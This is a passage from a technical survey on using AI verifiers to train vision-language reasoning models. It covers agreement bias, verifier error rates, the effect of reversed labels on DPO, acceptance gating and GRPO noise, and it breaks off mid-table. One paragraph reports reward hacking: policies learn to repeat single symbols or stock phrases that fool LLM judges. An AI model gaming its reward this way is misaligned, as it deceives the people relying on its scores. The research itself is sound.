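Training seems to matter more than size. In *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter verifier did about as well as GPT-4o on VisualProcessBench, although its mathematical training data covered only elementary problems. In *VRPRM*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025) reached 69.2 with a verifier that reasons before it judges a step. They used about 45,000 training examples, compared with 400,000 for VisualPRM.

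A newer base model can make up for a lack of special training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *OmniVerifier-M1* that an ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B scored 65.4% on ViVerBench, level with OmniVerifier-7B. They then rewarded verifiers for drawing a box around the error as well as for the right verdict, since a model can get a true-or-false verdict right by luck. This raised OmniVerifier-7B's score by 1.1 points and Qwen3-VL-8B's by 1.7, or roughly 40 and 60 more correct verdicts. Rewarding a written explanation instead of a box worked equally well but needed another model to grade the explanation.

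### Choosing among several answers

Using a verifier that barely beats guessing can be worse than using none. *MM-Verify* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by sampling several answers to each MathVista question and having a verifier choose among them. Its own verifier, MM-Verifier, is a fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B. GPT-4o wrote step-by-step checks of solutions, and the team trained the verifier only on checks whose verdict agreed with the answer key. This verifier then wrote more checks, which the team filtered in the same way and used for a second round of training.

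With answers from a Qwen2-VL model, the final accuracy was:

| How the answer is selected | 4 answers (%) | 8 answers (%) | 12 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | 57.1 | 61.1 | 62.9 |
| Untuned 7B judge | 57.9 | 54.5 | 54.4 |
| Untuned 72B judge | 53.4 | 56.2 | 55.7 |
| MM-Verifier (7B) | 59.8 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

When choosing among twelve answers, both untuned judges did much worse than taking the most frequent answer. The 7-billion-parameter judge also got worse as the number of answers grew, presumably because a larger pool contains more wrong answers that look convincing. Cobbe and colleagues saw the same decline in 2021, but only beyond 400 solutions. MM-Verifier avoided the decline, but with twelve answers it got only 12 more questions right out of 1,000 than taking the most frequent answer did.

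Wang and colleagues found a similar result with InternVL2.5-8B. When the model selected the best of eight of its own responses, its average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 33.2%, compared with 33.0% for a random choice. When VisualPRM made the selection, the average was about 41%.

### Most of the mistakes are approvals

InternVL2.5-8B is a poor judge because it approves almost every step. On VisualProcessBench its F1 score was 76.8 for right steps and 19.2 for wrong ones. Given how many steps of each kind the benchmark contains, those scores imply that it approved roughly 87% of the right steps and nearly as large a share of the wrong ones, so its approval carried almost no information about whether a step was right. Wang and colleagues read the judgements of several open models and found the same tendency to praise each step and mark it correct.

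Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call this tendency agreement bias. They asked multimodal models to judge whether software agents had succeeded in about 1,300 attempts at tasks on websites and desktop computers. They took the correct verdicts from scripts that inspect the final state of the website or computer, after fixing bugs in some of the scripts.

| Judge | Successes accepted (%) | Failures caught (%) |
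|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96 | 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92 | 57 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 84 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 78 |

In a typical error, an agent told to buy the cheapest product of some kind searches for it and buys the first result without sorting by price. The judge then writes a plausible argument that this was correct. Asking the judge for reasoning therefore doesn't reliably help, because the extra text can be a defense of a wrong verdict.

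Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts also helps little, because a single verdict on failed website tasks was right only 48% of the time. Forcing the judge to answer yes or no, without the option of "partial success", made the bias worse and lowered the share of these failures it caught from 47% to 36%.

The models often knew what success would look like. When Andrade and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Mini describe a successful outcome before seeing the attempt, the share of failures it caught rose from 40% to 65%, while the share of successes it accepted fell only from 96% to 92%. This suggests that seeing a finished attempt at least partly sways the model's judgment, and that missing knowledge doesn't explain all of its errors.

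These results come from judging an agent's clicks rather than reasoning traces, and the smallest open model in the table has 32 billion parameters. But the bias was stronger in weaker models, and Wang and colleagues saw it in open models of 8 billion parameters and up, so a small verifier probably has it too unless it is specially trained.

### What these scores leave out about the image

The verifiers tested on VisualProcessBench and ViVerBench receive the image, so their scores do not show how well a text-only verifier such as VerIPO's would do. On ViVerBench it would be close to chance, because the correct verdict depends on the picture. On VisualProcessBench it might do fairly well, since many wrong steps are errors of algebra or logic. VisualPRM is also useful on text-only problems. Using it to select among eight solutions to each MATH-500 problem raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from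 75.5% to 81.6%.

Jia and colleagues' comparison does not isolate what the image contributes, because their two judges also differed in other ways. Measuring that would require one verifier to judge the same steps with and without the image. These benchmarks also do not test the narrower job of VerIPO's verifier.

### Which way a verifier errs

Text-only research has better figures on the direction of error. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports the first three rows below. The others follow from precision and recall figures in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). That paper gave small models a reference answer and tested them only on responses that a rule checker had not accepted.

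| Verifier | Tested on | Wrong responses accepted | Right responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Maths, with artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Responses a rule checker rejected | About 5% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Responses a rule checker rejected | About 2% | 49% |
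| general-verifier (1.5B, trained to verify) | Responses a rule checker rejected | About 2% | 14% |

Rule checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that when three common checkers accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But they accepted only 86% of right answers on average. The figure was 78% on a harder dataset and, for one checker, 47% on general science. Some of the rejected answers were equal to the reference answer but in different units (3 hours and 180 minutes, for example).

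*TinyV* (2025) examined these false negatives and, as Gupta and Joshi report, found that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected responses it audited were correct. This is a share of rejections, not a false-negative rate. Small differences in set-up can also change the results greatly. In an audit cited by Gupta and Joshi, four configurations of standard checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten correct answers. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these problems because the answer is a single letter.

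Language models that judge responses tend to err by accepting wrong ones, as agreement bias would predict, but there are clear exceptions. AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model, rejected 39.2% of right responses and accepted hardly any wrong ones. This result may understate how often it accepts wrong responses, because artificially corrupted answers could be easier to spot than the policy's own mistakes.

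The small Qwen models also rejected far more than they accepted. They compared answers with a reference after the rule checker had dealt with the easy matches. The remaining cases often needed several steps of algebra to show that two expressions were equal, and the models frequently failed to recognize that they were. Training made a large difference here too, since the 1.5-billion-parameter general-verifier rejected far fewer right answers than the untuned 7-billion-parameter model.

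Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it tests and who built it, not on whether it is a program or a model. In programming tasks, for example, a fixed set of tests is a rule-based checker that often accepts wrong solutions. On one coding benchmark, the original tests passed 15.3% of samples that a more thorough set rejected, although inspection found that only about half of these apparent false positives were wrong.

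### Harder questions and stronger policies

Error rates also vary with the question and with the model that answered it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve text-only problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without reference answers. They rated each problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

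Verifiers wrongly rejected more correct answers as problems got harder. Gupta and Joshi found that they rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. This seems to happen because a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares results, so it rejects a correct answer when its own solution is wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake in its own solution.

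When a question has few options, a verifier that solves it and compares answers can do worse than a coin toss. If there are three options and the verifier always chooses a wrong one, it rejects every right response and accepts about half of the wrong ones, those that share its mistake. Zhou and colleagues saw below-chance results on hard reasoning problems, which included questions with three options. Multimodal training uses many multiple-choice questions, so a verifier without an answer key could have the same problem there.

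Verifiers caught a smaller share of wrong answers when a stronger model had written them, while the difficulty of the problem had no consistent effect. Qwen2.5-72B correctly rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the difference is not simply due to stronger models failing on harder problems.

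Whether a small verifier catches a mistake depends largely on the kind of mistake. Weak models contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or never state an answer. Strong models are more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. In the café video, a trace that counts six cups and later mentions five is easy to catch, but if it miscounts at the start and then subtracts correctly, the text alone doesn't reveal the error.

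A better verifier only partly solves the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, verification accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own ability to solve problems. On hard ones, it levelled off at around 65% in mathematics, however capable the verifier. Zhou and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as filters for sampled answers. GPT-4o's advantage shrank when the answers came from strong models, because both verifiers missed most of the errors. A small verifier can therefore be almost as good as a large one at filtering strong models' answers, but neither helps much. Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before giving a verdict showed the same decline when stronger models produced the answers.

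Other kinds of verifier show a similar trend. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that rule checkers missed more correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve questions whose answers take complicated forms. Andrade and colleagues found that agreement bias grew with the gap in ability between agent and judge. A small verifier might do somewhat better early in the training of a 7-billion-parameter policy than its VisualProcessBench score suggests, because the benchmark's solutions come from large models, whose mistakes are probably harder to find than those of such a policy.

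### Why one accuracy figure goes out of date

A verifier's accuracy depends on how many of the tested responses are correct. A verifier that accepts 95% of correct responses and 40% of wrong ones is 67% accurate if the policy is correct a fifth of the time, and 88% accurate if the policy is correct four-fifths of the time. An unchanged verifier can therefore seem to improve during training because the policy is improving.

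Accuracy can also hide how many of the attempts a verifier accepts are failures. In Andrade and colleagues' study, one judge of the desktop agent was 71% accurate, yet more than half of the attempts it accepted were failures, because the agent succeeded only 22% of the time.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) instead combines the two error rates as $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, which does not depend on how often the policy is right. It equals 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. It is 0.90 for the rule checker on MATH-500, 0.50 for the language model on the same test, and 0.59 for AceMath-7B-RM. The last two values are similar, but the language model mostly errs by accepting wrong answers and the reward model by rejecting correct ones, and these errors can affect training differently.

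Either rate can also change as the policy improves. Suppose a policy cuts its share of wrong responses from 60% to 30%, while the share of those wrong responses that the verifier catches drops from 68% to 17%, as it did between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. The verifier then wrongly accepts 25% of all responses, up from 19%, even though the policy makes half as many mistakes.

A fixed test set is also unlikely to include the responses that fool a verifier most reliably. Gupta and Joshi describe attacks that consisted only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 80.6% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%. A policy that produces one by chance during training can learn to repeat it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that was more accurate on fixed responses than the model it came from, but the policy still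 exploited it during training.

An error rate also doesn't show how mistakes are distributed. In a study of rule checkers that Gupta and Joshi cite, failures tended to cluster within the eight rollouts for a question, with a correlation of 0.53, although shared difficulty may explain part of this. A verifier that rejects all eight correct rollouts for one question makes as many mistakes as one that rejects a single correct rollout for each of eight questions, but it affects GRPO differently.

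Few studies have directly measured how a verifier's accuracy changes during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a process reward model that became less accurate as reinforcement learning went on. They treat the decline as a hypothesis for verifiers that have a reference answer, supported mainly by Zhou and colleagues' comparison of different models outside training. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B differ much more than a policy usually changes over one run, so the drop from 68% to 17% probably overstates the decline within a single run.

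## What verifier errors do to preference optimisation

DPO never receives a verifier's scores, so a verifier's mistake matters only if it changes which pairs enter the dataset or which response in a pair is labelled better. The most obvious such change is a preference reversal, where the wrong response is marked as chosen and the right one as rejected. Its effect on the policy can be derived exactly from the DPO loss. But reversals explain only part of the performance losses in the experiments below, because many of the training pairs contained no right response.

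### The update from a reversed pair

Suppose a pair contains a right response $y_R$ and a wrong response $y_W$. For either response $y$, let $\ell(y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy, as in the DPO loss. Define the margin

$$m=\ell(y_R)-\ell(y_W).$$

It is zero at the start of training and grows as the policy comes to favour the right response more than the reference policy does. Let $d$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_R\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_W\mid x)$, which is the direction that favours the right response further. A step of gradient descent moves the parameters in proportion to

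$$\underbrace{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,d}_{\text{correct pair}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{-\beta\,\sigma(\beta m)\,d}_{\text{reversed pair}}.$$

At the start of training, both logistic terms equal one half, so a reversed copy of a pair produces exactly the opposite update to a correct copy, and the two cancel.

The balance shifts as the policy improves. The reversed update is larger than the correct one by a factor of

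$$\frac{\sigma(\beta m)}{\sigma(-\beta m)}=e^{\beta m}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 20, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. A long response can reach that margin if training makes each of 400 tokens in the right response about 5% more likely and leaves the wrong response alone. DPO pushes harder on pairs that the policy ranks contrary to their labels. This is sensible when the labels are right, but it means that a wrong label pushes hardest against a policy that has already learned the right preference.

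Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, show that swapping the two responses changes the update by $\beta d$, whatever the margin. At the start of training, half of that change comes from losing a helpful push and half from adding a harmful one. At a margin of 20, the harmful push accounts for 88% of the change.

### Random reversals shorten the update

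Now suppose the verifier reverses a share $p$ of the pairs at random. At the start of training, the average update is

$$(1-p)\,d-p\,d=(1-2p)\,d,$$

where $d$ now stands for the average over all pairs. With 10% reversals the update keeps 80% of its length, with 30% it keeps 40%, and at 50% nothing is left. Below 50% it still points the right way.

Later in training, the heavier weight of the reversed pairs offsets their smaller number. If all pairs behaved alike, learning would stall once $e^{\beta m}=(1-p)/p$. For 10% reversals and $\beta=0.1$, this happens at a margin of about 22. Random reversals therefore limit how strongly the policy learns a preference without making it learn the wrong one.

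More data can compensate for reversed preferences. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) derives that when the two sides of a preference are hard to tell apart, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2p)^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $p$ is the fraction of pairs reversed. Compared with clean labels, that is 1.6 times as many pairs at 10% reversals and over six times as many at 30%. Im and Li also trained Llama-3.1-8B on short statements about a model's behaviour, flipping between none and half of the labels. Accuracy stayed high over a wide range of noise for a behaviour whose two sides lay far apart in the model's internal representation. For a behaviour with less separation, accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly as noise increased. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B separated the sides least and was the least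 robust to noise, which suggests that small policies need cleaner pairs. However, these experiments used only short statements and random flips.

If the error rate is known, a modified loss can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO, or rDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^+,y^-)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^-,y^+)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

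Here $\varepsilon$ is the assumed reversal rate, and the second term is the loss with the labels swapped. At the start of training, swapping the labels reverses the gradient, so the formula gives the ordinary gradient divided by $1-2\varepsilon$. This division restores the gradient length that random reversals removed. Later in training, the formula also makes reversed pairs less dominant. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factor of 7.4 above falls to about 4.1.

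### Systematic errors turn it

Verifier errors are not spread evenly across tasks. OmniVerifier-7B judged object positions fairly well but did little better than guessing on counts. Suppose that half of the preference pairs depend on reading text in an image and half on counting objects, and that improving the two skills requires parameter changes of equal length at right angles to each other. If the verifier gets every reading pair right and reverses 60% of the counting pairs, it reverses 30% of all pairs.

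With those reversals, the policy makes the full update for reading and takes a small step backwards in counting. If they were random, it would make 40% of the correct update in both skills. Written as (reading, counting), the correct update is $(1,1)$ and the actual one is $(1,-0.2)$, which points 56° away from it. rDPO with $\varepsilon=0.3$ would at first just make this update two and a half times as long, without correcting its direction. When Yang and colleagues chose which labels to flip so as to steer the policy, a correction that had worked well against random flips no longer did.

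Pairs of two wrong responses can also change the direction of the update. They never count as reversals, because neither response is right, but DPO still makes one more likely relative to the other. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024) proposes using such pairs deliberately, preferring the less wrong answer and keeping the pairs with larger score gaps. This requires a verifier that can grade degrees of wrongness. In a multiple-choice question, where two wrong letters are equally wrong, the verifier would have to grade them from the reasoning alone.

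### Fidelity and transferability

In 2026, researchers who used Google's Gemini models to label pairs for smaller visual models measured how far verifier errors turned the update. They compared three gradients. The first, $g_V$, comes from the pairs as the verifier labelled them. The second, $g^*$, comes from correct preferences on the same training questions. The third, $h^*$, comes from correct preferences on held-out questions. Gradient fidelity is

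$$F=\cos(g_V,g^*),$$

which is 1 if the verifier produces the same direction as correct labels would. Gradient transferability is

$$T=\cos(g^*,h^*),$$

which measures whether learning the training questions correctly would also help on new ones. The verifier does not affect $T$, as long as the set of questions and responses stays the same.

What matters in the end is the held-out alignment, $H=\cos(g_V,h^*)$. If it is positive, a small enough step along the verifier's direction lowers the loss on held-out questions. The angle between $g_V$ and $h^*$ can't exceed the sum of the other two angles, so $H$ is certain to be positive when

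$$\arccos F+\arccos T<\frac{\pi}{2}.$$

In the reading and counting example, suppose that all held-out questions involve counting. The two angles are then 56° and 45°, which add up to 101°, so the condition fails. $H$ is −0.20, which means training would make the policy worse on the held-out questions. Failing the condition does not always mean harm, because the three directions here lie in one plane, which is the worst case, and they rarely will in a model with billions of parameters.

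Computing $F$ requires correct labels for the training questions, and a developer who had those would not need the verifier. $F$ is therefore useful for diagnosing failures on a labelled sample. It also describes only small steps and the DPO loss, and a lower loss on held-out pairs does not necessarily mean more correct answers.

### Gains on MathVista, silent losses on MMMU

The researchers trained three policies, Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, each separately with Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.1 as the verifier. For every question, the policy wrote four candidate responses. The verifier judged them without an answer key, and its judgements determined the DPO pairs. Both verifiers are large commercial models, which probably provide better conditions for verifier-guided DPO than a small verifier would.

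The method raised accuracy on MathVista by 9.6 points on the training questions and 8.0 points on held-out ones. On MMMU, whose subjects range from art to engineering, accuracy on the training questions rose by an average of 3.52 points over the six combinations of policy and verifier, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.42 points.

The researchers call this silent negative transfer. A developer who checked the policy on its training questions, even with a perfect answer key, would have seen an improvement. Both results are possible because the policy can learn which answers go with the particular questions it has practised on without learning anything that applies elsewhere.

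With Qwen3-VL-4B as the policy and Gemini 3.1 as the verifier, gradient fidelity was 0.76 on MathVista but 0.29 on MMMU. The models were the same, so the drop must come from the questions and the responses to them. A verifier's success on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a new one.

For Qwen3-VL-8B with Gemini 2.5 on MMMU, fidelity was 0.38, transferability was 0.31 and held-out alignment was −0.13. If the verifier's errors were unrelated to what the held-out questions require, held-out alignment should be close to $F\times T$, which is 0.12. On MathVista, this rule of thumb predicts 0.59, close to the 0.61 the researchers measured. On MMMU, the measured value is much lower than predicted, so the errors worked against what the held-out questions require, much as the reversed counting pairs do in the example.

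The problem also grew during training. By the end, fidelity had dropped from 0.38 to 0.24 and held-out alignment from −0.13 to −0.22. These declines are consistent with the growing weight of reversed pairs, but the policy also changed, so they don't isolate that effect.

### Why correct preferences gained little

Gemini explains only part of the loss. Training on correct MMMU preferences instead of the verifier's raised held-out accuracy by only 0.80 points. That result was about 2.2 points better than with the verifier's preferences, but the gain was far smaller than the 8.0 points from verifier-labelled pairs on MathVista.

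Low transferability explains this. It is 0.31 on MMMU, compared with 0.78 in the MathVista measurement, so even a perfect update on the training questions points about 72° away from the update that held-out questions need. One likely reason is MMMU's breadth, since learning to read a circuit diagram does little for a question about a painting. Another is that "correct" here presumably means a right final answer, so some correct preferences will reward lucky guesses, as some of VerIPO's pairs do.

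The candidates themselves also limited what any verifier could do:

| Policy | Verifier | Questions with a right candidate (%) | Questions with a right chosen response (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemini 3.1 | 58 | 41 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemini 2.5 | 57 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 3.1 | 88 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 | 86 | 60 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 3.1 | 72 | 46 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 2.5 | 71 | 35 |

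In four of the six combinations, the chosen response was wrong more often than right. With Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemini 3.1, the policy produced no correct candidate for 42% of questions, and the verifier overlooked a correct one for another 17%. With Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5, the verifier overlooked a correct candidate more often (36% of questions) than the policy failed to produce one (29%).

A smaller experiment on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, includes the reversal rate. Training on 600 questions raised accuracy on them by 5.1 points and lowered accuracy on 300 held-out questions by 1.2 points, or about four questions. Only 48% of chosen responses were right, but just 10.8% of pairs were reversals. If reversals were the only problem and occurred at random, the update would have been 78% as long as it would have been without them. Roughly four-fifths of the wrong chosen responses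 were paired with another wrong response, so a filter aimed only at reversals would have left most of the pairs with a wrong chosen response in place.

### Accepting a pair by its chosen response

The researchers' remedy, asymmetric acceptance gating, keeps a pair only if the verifier is confident that the chosen response is right, regardless of the rejected response. DPO then trains on the remaining pairs.

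A more common filter keeps pairs with a wide gap between the two scores. Two made-up pairs show why this can fail. Both examples assume that each score is the true probability that its response is right, and that the two responses are right or wrong independently.

| Score of chosen response | Score of rejected response | Gap | Chance of a reversal | Chance that both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
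| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2% | 43% |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 4% | 1% |

A filter based on the gap keeps the first pair and drops the second, which is reasonable for avoiding reversals. But the gap in the first pair is wide mainly because the rejected response is obviously bad, so it is weak evidence that the chosen one is right, and in nearly half of such pairs DPO would reinforce a wrong answer. Gating keeps the second pair and drops the first. It accepts many pairs in which both responses are right, which provide less information about correctness but are also less likely to push the policy towards wrong answers.

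Filtering MMMU pairs showed the same pattern. The table shows the share of chosen responses that were correct as each filter became stricter. The symmetric filter treats both responses in a pair alike. The figures cover only pairs with a usable confidence score, so the unfiltered shares are higher than those above.

| Pairs kept | 4B policy, gated (%) | 4B policy, symmetric (%) | 8B policy, gated (%) | 8B policy, symmetric (%) |
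|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52 | 52 | 54 | 54 |
| 80% | 63 | 51 | 64 | 53 |
| 60% | 81 | 49 | 77 | 50 |
| 40% | 87 | 47 | 78 | 40 |

With the 4-billion-parameter policy, gating discarded 40 of every 100 pairs, and about 37 of those 40 had an incorrect chosen response. The symmetric filter discarded more correct chosen responses than incorrect ones, so it did worse than dropping pairs at random.

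The results in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also support focusing on the chosen response. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on chat data and scored the responses with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. Better chosen responses, with a similar gap between chosen and rejected scores, raised the model's win rate on a chat benchmark by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen responses raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. They also showed mathematically that when the rejected responses come from the current policy and $\beta$ is small, DPO is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, so a wrong chosen response does nearly the same damage as a wrong worked example.

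Other evidence favours wide gaps. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that, with 200 responses per prompt, training on pairs with small gaps worked poorly. The best pairs combined a response at or near the top of the score range with one two standard deviations below the mean. These findings can be reconciled because the top of 200 responses is probably good if the scores are reliable, so a clear contrast helps. With four candidates and an unreliable verifier, the chosen response may be poor even when the gap is wide.

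Selecting the top-ranked response, unlike gating, always accepts a candidate, even when every candidate is bad. *Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges* (2026) illustrates the danger in a different task, outlining structures in medical images. With a weak judge, strictly selecting top-ranked candidates could make the model markedly worse, while randomly chosen pairs did comparatively well.

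A verifier that is good at picking answers may still produce poor preference pairs. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026), the same critic ranked candidates under several scoring rules, and each rule supplied 4,000 pairs for training the same base model. On a measure based on 16 attempts per problem, the model scored 0.758 with pairs ranked using a hard requirement, 0.596 with pairs ranked by a plain sum, and 0.571 with the weighting that had looked best for picking a single top answer. The best-of-several tests that researchers often use to compare verifiers may therefore be a poor guide to their value for DPO.

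### What gating gained

Gating raised fidelity and held-out alignment in the gradient measurements:

| Task, policy and verifier | Fidelity | Transferability | Held-out alignment | Sum of the two angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, 4B, Gemini 3.1 | 0.76 → 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.70 | 79° → 69° |
| MMMU, 8B, Gemini 2.5 | 0.38 → 0.66 | 0.31 | −0.13 → 0.22 | 140° → 121° |

On MMMU the sum of the angles stays well above 90°, so the bound guarantees nothing for gating, the one fix that worked, even though the measured alignment has become positive. The new alignment of 0.22 is close to the product of fidelity and transferability, 0.20, so gating seems to have mostly removed the errors that pushed against the held-out questions, leaving errors that were roughly neutral. For the 4-billion-parameter policy with Gemini 3.1, fidelity rose less, from 0.29 to 0.42, which still leaves the update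 65° from the correct one.

Gating beat unfiltered training in all six MMMU combinations. In the ScienceQA experiment, the held-out score rose by 2.3 points with gating, instead of falling by 1.2. Gating also raised the share of chosen responses that were correct from 48% to 66% and halved the reversal rate.

The researchers also compared it with other ways of handling a noisy verifier. Unfiltered DPO finished below the untrained policy, while every method in this table finished above it:

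| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| rDPO | 52.0 |
| DPO weighted by the verifier's confidence | 52.4 |
| DPO with a threshold for each response | 52.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on gated chosen responses | 53.1 |
| DPO on gated pairs | 54.0 |
| DPO on gated pairs, put in the correct order | 54.8 |

Differences of half a point are too small to rank the methods in the middle. Plain fine-tuning on the gated responses came within a point of gated DPO, as the analysis by Pan and colleagues would suggest. Most of the benefit comes from selecting good responses to imitate, and contrasting them with rejected responses adds little.

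Correcting the preference order within the gated pairs added only 0.8 points, so few of the remaining errors mattered. The researchers also note that training on all pairs with correct labels can transfer less well than training on gated pairs with the verifier's own labels. Gating changes which questions the policy practises on as well as how many labels are wrong. It may favour questions the policy can solve properly over those where it got lucky, but none of these comparisons tests that directly.

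A very strict gate limits improvement because it leaves little to learn from. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, accuracy on the training questions rose by 10.2 to 10.8 points when the gate kept 40% to 70% of pairs. When it kept only 20%, the chosen responses were right 92% of the time, but the gain fell to 7.1 points. These gains are an unreliable basis for choosing a threshold, because accuracy on the training questions had not revealed the losses on MMMU.

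Gating also depends on the verifier being less confident when it is wrong. A small verifier with strong agreement bias might approve nearly everything with high confidence, and then no threshold would separate good responses from bad ones. The gating experiments used only Gemini.

### Small open verifiers in the first version

The first version of the same study, from June 2026, did use small verifiers. It used a different set of models and no asymmetric gating, so its numbers shouldn't be compared with those above. The main policy was Qwen3-VL-2B, and a second was Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The verifiers were four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

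On MathVista, all four helped the 2-billion-parameter policy, which started at 46.5%:

| Verifier | Verifier's accuracy on the grading task (%) | Policy's accuracy after DPO (%) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.5 | 52.0 | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.5 | 55.7 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0 | 54.0 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0 | 55.1 | 5 |

The 7-billion-parameter verifier graded less accurately than the 3-billion-parameter one, but the policy gained more with it. Size was therefore a poor predictor of grading accuracy, which did not reliably predict the policy's gain. The reported spread was 2.5 to 3.5 points, so the order of the four policies is uncertain.

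On MMMU, every verifier made both policies worse. The 2-billion-parameter policy lost between 3.4 and 10.9 points, and the losses tended to be larger with less accurate verifiers. Most settings had only two runs. If each test used 200 questions, as a related MathVista experiment did, a single score would have a standard error of about 3.5 points from chance alone. The smallest loss could then be noise, but noise probably doesn't explain the largest loss or the fact that scores fell with every verifier.

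The DPO loss kept falling throughout, as it can with wrong labels, because it measures how well the policy agrees with the labels it received. Even with correct labels, a falling loss proves little. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes likelihood displacement, in which the loss falls while the preferred responses become less probable. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it also falls when both become less likely, provided the rejected one drops faster. *ACPO* (2026) reports this pattern in vision-language models trained with standard DPO, where the chosen response's likelihood rose briefly and then declined for the rest of training.

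The June version also contains a theorem about training on only one pair per question, the highest-scored response against the lowest-scored one. If these pairs move the policy in the same average direction as random pairs, and vary less, the gradient is less noisy. A small simulation matched the predicted reduction in noise to within 0.02. The assumption about direction fails when the verifier is confidently wrong, because its most extreme scores are then the most misleading. The researchers suggest that this caused the losses on MMMU. They tried to measure the gradient's variance on a real vision-language model but did not get a result, so the explanation remains a conjecture for the small verifiers.

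The losses were larger in the June version than in the Gemini version, where they averaged 1.42 points. Weaker verifiers may well be the reason, but the policies were also smaller, and Im and Li's results suggest that wrong labels harm smaller policies more. Comparing the two versions therefore can't separate the effect of verifier quality from that of policy size.

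## What verifier errors do to group-based policy optimisation

DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the rate of verifier errors in its data stays the same throughout training. GRPO samples new rollouts after every update. If the verifier wrongly rewards some behaviour, the policy produces it more often in later groups, the verifier rewards it again, and the error rate rises as training goes on. Random errors cannot grow in this way, and GRPO can still learn when there are many of them.

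### Random errors shrink the signal

Suppose the verifier accepts every wrong response with the same probability $\rho^+$ and rejects every right one with the same probability $\rho^-$, whatever else the responses contain. The expected reward of rollout $i$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r_i \mid r^*_i] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*_i,$$

which is $\rho^+$ for a wrong response and $1-\rho^-$ for a right one. The constant $\rho^+$ is part of every rollout's expected reward, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean:

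$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde r_i-\operatorname{mean}(\tilde r)\mid r^*\big] = J\,\big(r^*_i-\operatorname{mean}(r^*)\big),\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

On average, each mean-centred reward keeps its direction and shrinks by the factor $J$, which statisticians call Youden's index.

In the café example, suppose four of eight rollouts give the right answer. The verifier rejects one of them and accepts one of the four wrong ones, so both error rates are a quarter and $J$ is 0.5.

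| Rollouts | Number | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 3 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Right, missed | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
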